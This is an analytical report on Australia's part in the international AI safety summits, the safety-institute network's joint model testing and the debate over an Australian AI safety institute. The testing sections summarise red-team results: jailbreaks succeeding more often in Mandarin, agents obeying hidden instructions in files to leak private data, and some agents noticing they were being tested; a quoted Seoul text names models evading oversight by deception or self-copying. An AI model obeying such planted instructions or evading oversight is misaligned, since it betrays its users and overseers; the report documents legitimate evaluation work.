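# Australia at the international AI safety summits, from Bletchley Park onward

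## What Australia signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the international AI safety summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and, increasingly, its benefits. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one joint statement, and Australia joined the main one every time.

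The first summit focused fairly narrowly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Later hosts widened the subject, and the summits' titles and texts changed accordingly. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

### Why a declaration is not law

None of these statements is a treaty. Whether a document binds states under international law depends mainly on whether they intended it to. Drafters normally show that intent by writing that the parties "shall" do things and by adding clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts contain no such clauses. In them, governments "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "take note", often alongside "as appropriate" or a reference to national circumstances.

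Australia also treats summit declarations differently from treaties. The government normally tables a treaty in Parliament, where a joint committee examines it, and Parliament must pass any change to domestic law that the treaty requires. A summit declaration requires none of these steps. An Australian company would not break the law by ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, and nobody could sue the Australian government for failing to carry it out.

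"Signed" is a loose term here, though Australian ministers and officials use it freely. The Bletchley text ends with a list of "countries represented", and the New Delhi text with a list of "endorsing" countries and organisations. In each case Australia gave a non-binding political undertaking. Its force lies in what other governments and critics at home can fairly hold ministers to afterwards, so the exact wording matters.

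### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence, and Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, represented Australia, according to *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department). The department handles the summits for the government.

Husic took part in the ministers' discussions. Before he left, the industry department said in *Visit to UK to discuss global collaboration on safe and responsible AI* that he planned to describe work already under way in Australia and discuss possible "guardrails" for transparency, accountability and fairness. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met AI companies to talk about testing. The official record of that meeting lists Australia without naming a person, but Marles presumably attended,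 because Husic was assigned to the ministers' track.

The main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries agreed on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the declaration's central passages, the governments accepted that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or fail to keep them under control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems.

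What the countries then proposed to do about it comes as an agenda in two parts, which the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out in full:

- They would identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them together, keeping it up to date as the models improve.
- They would build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", covering matters such as transparency by developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public sector expertise.

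The word "respective" in the second part means that each government was to make its own policies, and the signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. Australia therefore undertook to have some policy aimed at these risks, but not to legislate, to regulate any particular class of model, or to do anything by a given date.

The 29 signatories listed in the Bletchley Declaration are the EU and 28 countries, including Australia, China, India and the United States. Australian sources give different numbers depending on whether they count Australia and the EU, but all three match the list. Husic's announcement had Australia signing "alongside the EU and 27 countries". The industry department elsewhere counted Australia as one of 28 countries, plus the EU. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote that Australia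 had joined 28 other countries and governments. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

The leaders' meeting on testing was more selective. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but China did not. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public sector capability for testing and to share results where they could do so securely. They also recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries. This role is less relevant to Australia, which mostly uses frontier models built elsewhere, though the document also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed. The document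 is a chair's statement of what the session concluded, so it is even weaker than the declaration.

At the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Australia did not announce an institute of its own, but it promised to work with Britain's and to "share expertise, knowledge and learnings". This was its most concrete commitment apart from taking a place on the panel overseeing a new international scientific report.

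Husic seems to have been only moderately worried about the summit's main concern. According to Information Age, he told reporters that a robot takeover troubled him less than the spread of AI-generated disinformation. While there, he also signed an unrelated statement with the UK on quantum technologies.

On 3 November, the day after the summit closed, Marles, Husic and Foreign Minister Penny Wong announced that Australia had joined the Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a United States initiative separate from the summit. It calls on states to keep their military uses of AI consistent with international humanitarian law, to train personnel adequately and to employ safeguards, as Australia's Department of Defence explained in *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023). This declaration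 is easy to confuse with the Bletchley Declaration because both date from the same week, involved two of the same ministers and use much of the same vocabulary. But the Bletchley Declaration has no provisions on armed forces, so a claim about what Australia promised on military AI has to be based on the American text.

### Seoul, May 2024

Australia agreed to all three intergovernmental documents from the Seoul summit. The full texts are in the industry department's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

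Ten countries and the EU agreed to the nine-paragraph Seoul Declaration at a leaders' session on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", asked for national governance frameworks that work together, and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies. The same leaders agreed to an annex that day, the Seoul Statement of Intent. It deals only with the science of AI safety: sharing evaluations and data, tracking incidents, making testing methods compatible, and an "ambition" to develop an international network.

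A larger group, 27 countries and the EU, followed with the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. It is longer and in places much more specific. The ministers recognised that they had a role in establishing frameworks to manage frontier AI risks. They gave examples of possible severe risks, such as a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons, or one that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

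A fourth text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is often mentioned alongside these. It is a set of pledges by companies and was not meant for governments to sign, though the leaders took note of it in the Seoul Declaration.

Australia was in the small group of ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, the same ten whose leaders discussed testing at Bletchley. The others were South Korea and Singapore, which both have advanced AI industries, and the members of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US).

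Australia did not speak at the leaders' session in Seoul, which was held by video link. The New Daily (2024) reported beforehand, citing a South Korean presidential official, that the organisers had invited Australia. But Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, listed the governments that attended and added that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". The Prime Minister of Canada gave a matching list of attendees. The declaration opens with leaders "representing Australia" and others having "gathered" on 21 May, but this is a diplomatic formula and, in Australia's case, inaccurate.

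Australia attended the ministers' session in person. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists it among the main participants, as does the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Both lists name governments rather than people, and the industry department (2024) named no one in its own account, so it is unclear whether a minister or an official represented Australia.

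Not much should be read into Australia's absence from the first session, since joining a text without attending was evidently normal. The British list names only 20 governments as participants, while 27 countries adopted the Ministerial Statement. Eight of those 27, including New Zealand, the Netherlands and Indonesia, are not on the list. China attended the ministers' session but did not adopt the statement. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not adopt it either, while Mexico and New Zealand adopted it without having joined the Declaration.

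After the summit, the industry department announced that Australia would join the international network of safety institutes, although it had no such institute at the time. The department would coordinate Australia's participation.

### Paris, February 2025

As far as the public record shows, Australia sent only officials to the Paris summit. A photograph published by the industry department shows Helen Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, and Lynette Wood, the Australian ambassador to France, with three colleagues and Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister who attended as head of the OECD. The department named no Australian minister in its account of the summit.

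Australia's delegation to Paris did not include a minister, but the country seems to have done more behind the scenes there than at either earlier summit. It sat on the steering committee and in the working groups that prepared the outcomes. With Malaysia, it co-chaired official side events on building safe and responsible AI in the region. It joined the Network of AI Observatories on Work, a voluntary arrangement to share knowledge about AI and employment, and took part in the "Trust in AI" track, which continued the safety work from Bletchley and Seoul. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, led the country's involvement in a separate statement about gender-based online harassment and abuse.

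Australia signed the main text in Paris, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. According to the department's summary, it reaffirms an approach to AI that is human rights-based, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The emphasis had shifted away from severe risks from frontier models and towards access, sustainability and work.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. China, India, Japan and Canada all signed. Paris was the only one of the four summits where Australia joined the main statement and its two closest security partners did not. The industry department did not mention the split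 in its account. Signing was the easiest course for Australia, which had helped prepare the outcomes, and signing required little of it, though the signature could also be seen as a small act of independence.

In Paris on 11 February, Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, signed a separate joint declaration on data governance with its counterparts from South Korea, France, Ireland and the UK. According to *Data governance and AI* (2025), published by the French regulator CNIL, the five authorities committed to clarifying the legal bases on which AI systems may process personal data, sharing information about security measures, monitoring the effects of AI, reducing legal uncertainty for innovators, and cooperating with regulators in fields such as competition and consumer protection. These commitments concern how the regulators will do their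 existing jobs and do not commit the Australian government to new law. The British regulator could sign even though the British government had declined to sign the main statement.

### New Delhi, February 2026

A minister represented Australia again in New Delhi. In an article for an Indian business newspaper during the summit, Andrew Charlton, the Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, wrote that he was proud to "lead the Australian delegation" (Charlton (2026), in *20 years of partnership*). *India's AI market is heating up* (2026), from Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, describes the delegation as "led by Austrade". Both are probably right, with Charlton heading the government party and Austrade running the trade mission that came with it.

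The mission was large, with an Australian pavilion, software companies such as Atlassian and Canva, several start-ups, Deakin and Monash universities, and a few policy organisations. Charlton's programme also leaned towards business. The industry department's *Visit to India to promote Australia's National AI Plan* lists plans for a speech on giving workers more say as AI spreads, meetings with his American, British, Canadian and Indian counterparts, and talks with technology companies about investing in Australia. In the National AI Plan, from December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws, supported by a safety institute. Charlton did some work on safety at the summit, where he signed a memorandum with Canada on AI testing, according to the industry department's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*.

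*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists Australia among the countries that endorsed the declaration. The list also includes China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both declined to sign the Paris statement.

The New Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February, but it came out late on Saturday 21 February with 88 endorsements, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not yet the other two. The headline's "91 nations" is slightly off, since the total includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural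 Development, a UN agency. Australia was among the original 88.

Broad agreement was fairly easy to reach because the New Delhi declaration committed its endorsers to little. Fortune called it nonbinding, and the endorsers repeatedly "take note" of charters, platforms and sets of principles, nearly all of them labelled "voluntary". The declaration covers skills, energy efficiency, access to computing, AI in science and economic growth, but does not mention frontier AI. Governments had written of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, but in New Delhi they noted the importance of understanding "potential security aspects" and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. "Theoretical" is a loaded word, but the texts clearly show the shift. An Australian who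 wanted to hold the government to something on frontier risk would find very little in the New Delhi declaration and would have to go back to what Australia signed in Seoul.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin made the offer in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the next summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Australia has no publicly known role in preparing either meeting.

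| Summit | Who represented Australia | Documents Australia joined | What Australia undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Richard Marles and Ed Husic | Bletchley Declaration | To help build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks, to develop its own risk-based policies, and to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Nobody at the leaders' session; an unnamed representative at the ministers' session | Seoul Declaration, Seoul Statement of Intent, Seoul Ministerial Statement | To support cooperation on safety science and join the international network; it also recognised a role in setting frameworks for frontier AI |
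| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Officials, among them Helen Wilson and Ambassador Lynette Wood | Paris statement; the privacy regulator separately signed the data protection declaration | To support an inclusive approach based on human rights, and to join a network on AI and work |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Andrew Charlton | New Delhi Declaration | Continued cooperation on voluntary initiatives, with no specific national action |

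## Australia's part in the scientific work that the summits began

Australia has taken part from the start in two scientific projects that the summits began and that have continued since. The Bletchley Park summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The Seoul summit led to an international network of government bodies that work out together how to test AI models.

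### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then the US Secretary of Commerce, launched the network at the Seoul summit, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its ten founding members, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All of them except Kenya had agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent, as had Germany and Italy, which did not join the network. The United States was the first chair, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

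The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the network's members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". This wording suited Australia, which was in the second group. Officials from the industry department represented it.

Members presented their second round of joint tests in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the summit there. In July the network's directors met in Vancouver, alongside a large machine learning conference, and the industry department again represented Australia. At the meeting, Australia and Canada published a research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content, work the two countries had led. This is the clearest case of Australian leadership in the network.

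At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. MLex, a trade publication, ran the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, while Australia had announced an institute with the word in its name only days before the meeting. The official reason fits the network's joint tests, which were mostly about how to measure, but it doesn't explain why the members removed "safety".

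The network met again in Seoul in mid-2026 and finished its first best-practice guide for outside organisations that evaluate AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep usable records.

### Three rounds of joint testing

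The guide draws on a field where small technical choices can change a result, as the network's first exercise showed. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They used two public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, one on school mathematics and the other on reading comprehension. The American team also ran a third, covering fourteen languages.

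On the mathematics questions, Singapore at first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, depending largely on how much effort each team put into its instructions to the model. In the third test, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

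The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept and does not present the results as new findings about Llama's safety. It acknowledges that at least two of the benchmarks were probably "saturated", meaning that models already score too near the top for the test to tell them apart.

Australia's part in this first round is undocumented. The three leaders acknowledged "input" from other members without naming them. The Australian AI Safety Institute lists work to "improve how countries test foundation models" among Australia's contributions, but the matching page, the industry department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), describes the second exercise, which was on languages.

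In the second exercise, published in February 2025, Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. It used almost 700 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Native speakers judged whether each response was acceptable, and the organisers compared their verdicts with a third AI model's evaluations.

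Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The AI judge disagreed with the humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. A common reason was that the judge accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

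Australia repeated the Mandarin tests independently, on a slightly different computing set-up, to see whether the difference affected the results. It also wrote the chapter on Mandarin, with technical help from Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The Australians found that several types of jailbreak worked more than half the time in Mandarin. They also found that both models, when asked about taking revenge on drug buyers who had not paid, objected to the revenge but did not point out that selling the drugs was illegal.

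Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results came from a single run per language, that most languages had few annotators, and that some prompts translated badly. One Canadian annotator pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright has expired.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The first of its two parts, led by Singapore, tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

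The results were much worse than for conversation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller. These figures understate safety somewhat, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task for technical reasons. The AI judges were less reliable too, disagreeing with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

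Australia checked Singapore's English annotations, proposed extra metrics and again covered Mandarin. When a harmless task contained hidden instructions to leak information, the larger model passed 84% of the time in English but only 56% in Mandarin. Small differences between languages mean little because there were so few tasks. Seah and colleagues note that a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. They ran each combination of model and language once, with simulated tools, and a few agents detected that the situation was not real.

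In the second part, on cybersecurity, Australia was one of only three members to run the tests, along with the EU and the UK, which led. They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, and varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes.

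Faults in the test environment, such as a puzzle that gave the wrong file name, may have affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues caution that they tested only two models and a few variations, and that their margins of error are wide. In their detailed results, Model E did worse when its answers were made more random and Model F did not, but in their summary the two models are swapped.

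The industry department credits five organisations with helping in both exercises: Data61, the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, the non-profit Gradient Institute, and the companies Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The two reports list contributors without affiliations, but the names seem to be grouped by country. On that basis, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the languages report had seven Australian authors and the agents report had 14. Five people, including Qinghua Lu, appear in both groups.

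Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. The published results therefore cover none of the models released since mid-2025, which are far more capable.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the report at Bletchley Park as "State of the Science". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and each country invited to that summit nominates a member of the panel that advises him.

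Australia's first nominee was Bronwyn Fox, then CSIRO's chief scientist and a specialist in carbon fibre and composite materials. According to Research Australia, an association for health and medical research, the minister appointed her in October 2023, which would have been just before the summit. By February 2024, the Australian Government was publicly describing her as Australia's representative in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). That month it also appointed her to a temporary group advising on domestic AI rules.

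Fox served on the panel for the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). She moved to the University of New South Wales that July and was still Australia's representative for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

The seat was then vacant for a time. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listed Australia as "Awaiting nomination" in a list of panel members updated on 4 July 2025. Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, has since filled the seat. The industry department's *First key update* (2025) names him as Australia's representative for the October 2025 update, and he kept the role for the second full edition in February 2026.

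More than 100 experts contributed to that latest edition, and Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists Zhu among its 92 authors. The industry department's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names four Australian organisations that also contributed: the Gradient Institute; Harmony Intelligence; the Indigenous-led consultancy Old Ways, New; and the policy group Good Ancestors. All but Good Ancestors had also helped with the 2025 edition. The department does not explain what each organisation did.

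A seat on the panel gives a country limited influence. The panel "provided technical feedback only", in Bengio's words, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. An Australian minister can therefore cite the report as evidence that a risk exists, but not as an international recommendation to regulate it.

### Agreements with the United Kingdom and Canada

Australia has also signed two bilateral memorandums of understanding on AI safety. Andrew Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, signed the one with Britain while the Australian institute was still being set up. According to the industry department's summary, the two institutes aim to share information on new AI capabilities, risks and testing methods, jointly research how to measure and manage risks, and support the international network.

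The agreement with Canada, which Charlton signed in New Delhi, covers many of the same subjects. The two countries will exchange information and develop tools and methods for testing AI systems throughout their life cycle. The main addition is an exchange of what Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls "talent". If it happens, this exchange could matter more than the rest of the agreement, because a new institute needs people who have tested advanced models before.

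The governments announced no budget, deadline or staffing level with either agreement. For now, the agreements are best read as permission for the institutes to work together, and their value will depend on whether joint research follows.

### Is Australia's role "pivotal"?

The government wrote in the National AI Plan of December 2025 that Australia was "playing a pivotal role in advancing global AI safety science". The industry department's *Keep Australians safe* bases this claim on Australia's participation in the network's testing and in the International AI Safety Report. But ten members take part in the testing and about thirty countries in the report, so participation alone can't show that Australia's role is pivotal.

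Adan and colleagues recorded who led, who ran models and who was credited in the network's three exercises, which allows a better test.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors, languages report | Authors, agents report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | Did not take part |
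| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| EU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Australia's record in the three exercises is respectable for a country that had no safety institute during any of them. Only Singapore and the UK ran models more often, and no member had more authors on the agents report, where Australians were a fifth of the total. The author counts are estimates, however, and don't show how much each person contributed.

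Australia led none of the exercises, which is the case against calling its role "pivotal". Singapore and the UK chose most of the methods, built the main tools and led the analysis. The papers that members published around the 2026 guide came from Singapore, Canada and France, not Australia.

There is less evidence on staff and funding, and it gives the government's claim little support. The government gave no figures for either, and much of the technical expertise came from CSIRO, a university and small private organisations. This reliance on outside expertise has continued since the institute opened. Its first publication, in August 2026, was a study of the risks that arise when different organisations' AI agents interact, and the department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). Buying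 in expertise is a sensible way for a small institute to start, but it makes Australia's contribution depend on a few outside groups.

Australia has been one of the network's more active members after Singapore and the UK. Without Australia, the network would have lost its Mandarin analysis and one of three teams on the cybersecurity tests, but the exercises would probably have gone ahead in much the same form, so "pivotal" is too strong a description of its role.

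## Whether the Seoul Declaration obliged Australia to create an AI safety institute

The text of the Seoul Declaration did not oblige Australia to create an AI safety institute. In it, Australia supported the creation of such institutes in general and agreed to cooperate with them. When Australia joined the international network in 2024, it was represented by a government department, while most other members had an institute. Campaigners soon argued that Australia was breaking a promise it had made in Seoul. They won the political argument despite the declaration's wording, and in November 2025 two ministers announced an Australian institute and said it delivered on a commitment made in Seoul.

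### The advocates' case

By August 2024, Australians for AI Safety, a campaign coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors, was telling journalists that Australia and the other participants in Seoul had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes" (*AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, 2024). The campaign also complained that Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had not said what Australia would do about this.

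The following March, the campaign published an open letter in which AI experts asked the next government for an institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. The press release, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), said that Australia was the only signatory that had not yet established an institute. Greg Sadler, the campaign's coordinator, said that formally committing to specific actions and then failing to follow through set "a dangerous precedent".

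The fullest argument appeared in April 2025 on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) repeats the "only signatory" claim and gives three reasons why the delay mattered. It argues that international norms were eroding, which made it a bad time to break commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the EU. It adds that the United States was deregulating its technology sector, which made the companies building frontier AI less likely to deal with the risks at the source. Finally, it argues that if a country depends on others for technical knowledge of AI safety, they may use that dependence as a bargaining chip.

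The article also argues that an institute that only tests and advises would be much less likely than an AI Act to be drawn into a trade dispute. An American industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had already complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed AI rules.

None of this depends on the declaration being legally binding. Governments keep non-binding promises mainly because they want others to keep theirs, and Australia, as a middle-sized country that builds no frontier models, has more to lose than most if governments stop keeping them. The advocates could also have pointed out that Australia was one of only ten countries behind the declaration, and that the leaders clearly expected the network to consist largely of institutes.

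### What paragraph 4 commits governments to

The campaign's quotation is accurate but leaves out the words before and after it. In paragraph 4 of the declaration, which the industry department reproduces in full, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies".

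The wording of this sentence counts against the advocates in two ways. First, the leaders "support" work already under way, which a government can do without having any such work of its own. Second, the "and/or" lets a country take part through a research programme or some other institution. If the drafters had wanted each signatory to found an institute, they could have written that each would do so.

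The other Seoul texts support the same reading. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders "commend" the work of creating institutions and share an "ambition" to develop a network. The Ministerial Statement comes closest to an undertaking. In it, ministers "plan to" share best practices and test data and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, but through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions".

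Australia therefore needed some body able to do this work. The industry department took that view in 2024, when it announced that Australia would join the network and that the department itself would coordinate activities "across our AI ecosystem". It didn't mention founding an institute. Australia could also draw on CSIRO, whose researchers helped with the joint tests, so the department's lack of a testing laboratory doesn't mean that the text required an institute. It is still fair to criticise the policy on the grounds that a policy department is a poor substitute for an institute.

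### Was Australia the only signatory without one?

A check of the ten countries and the EU that signed the declaration shows that the "only signatory" claim is false. The claim still spread widely, and InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (November 2025) repeated it as fact.

The campaign's August 2024 release named the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as having moved to create institutes, and all six had one by the end of that year. The EU had its AI Office, a part of the European Commission that is also responsible for enforcing rules on general-purpose models. France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. INESIA is a weaker example because it coordinates existing public bodies and has no legal existence of its own.

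That leaves Germany and Italy, which the campaign's list did not include. Neither is known to have had an AI safety institute in the spring of 2025, and neither had joined the international network. Both had agencies doing related work, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency. If such agencies meet the commitment, so do Australia's industry department and CSIRO. If the commitment requires a dedicated institute, Australia was one of three signatories without one.

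Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it would have been accurate to say that by early 2025 Australia was the only one of those nine without a dedicated body. This is embarrassing for a country that says it leads in AI safety science, but it reflects on Australia's standing in the network and does not show that Australia broke a promise.

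### What ministers and officials thought Australia had promised

The campaign went further in May 2025, when *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) said that Husic had personally promised an institute at the Seoul summit. The summit's published texts are joint statements in the name of all the leaders or ministers, and they record no separate promise by Husic or Australia. Husic is not known to have described the declaration as a promise to build an institute.

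Husic's successors did describe the institute as a commitment made in Seoul. At the press conference on 25 November 2025, Andrew Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering. Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic as industry minister, agreed that it was "a commitment that Australia signed up to" (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). On ABC radio he said more bluntly, "We signed up to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in 2024 in Seoul" (Ayres, *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*).

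Their officials had been more careful. The industry department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes a brief to ministers cleared the day before the announcement. The brief says that the institute would reaffirm Australia's "commitment to collaborate with international partners on AI safety", and cites Bletchley, Seoul and Paris together rather than Seoul alone. The ministers' written announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, does not mention Seoul. On its website, the institute describes the Seoul Declaration as confirming a commitment "to advance the science of AI safety".

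Outside observers were also divided. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre, welcomed the announcement as confirming a 2024 commitment to join the network. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), described a commitment to strengthen international cooperation.

The ministers' statements are very weak evidence of what Australia agreed to in May 2024. Neither man held his portfolio then, and a minister announcing something popular benefits from calling it a promise kept. The statements matter more for the future, because this government has told the public that Australia committed to an institute and could hardly close it and argue that paragraph 4 had never required one.

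### From a Senate inquiry to an announcement

Parliament first seriously considered an institute through the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which the Senate set up in March 2024. Sadler told the committee that August that the existing National AI Centre promoted the use of AI and so had a "competing requirement with safety". He wanted a separate institute like Britain's, focused on the next generation of frontier models. Lee Hickin, a Microsoft executive, also supported an Australian institute. David Pocock, an independent senator, heard what Canada and the UK were spending on theirs and said, "That seems very doable to me."

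None of the committee's 13 recommendations in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) is for a safety institute; the first is for dedicated legislation on high-risk AI. Only Pocock called for one, recommending in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) that the government fund a "national AI safety centre" in the next budget.

Labor probably did not promise an institute at the 2025 election, although some accounts say it did. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025), for example, describes the announcement as "fulfilling a promise made by Labor prior to the last election". But three days before the vote, the campaigners released a scorecard of party positions, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It showed the Greens, three small parties and Pocock in favour of an institute, and gave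 Labor and the opposition Coalition question marks. The campaigners would have had good reason to publicise a Labor pledge. The "promise" was probably the Seoul Declaration, which predates the election.

Hundreds of experts and members of the public had signed the open letter by the time Ayres received it on his first day as minister, in May 2025. By then, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also called for an institute, according to Information Age.

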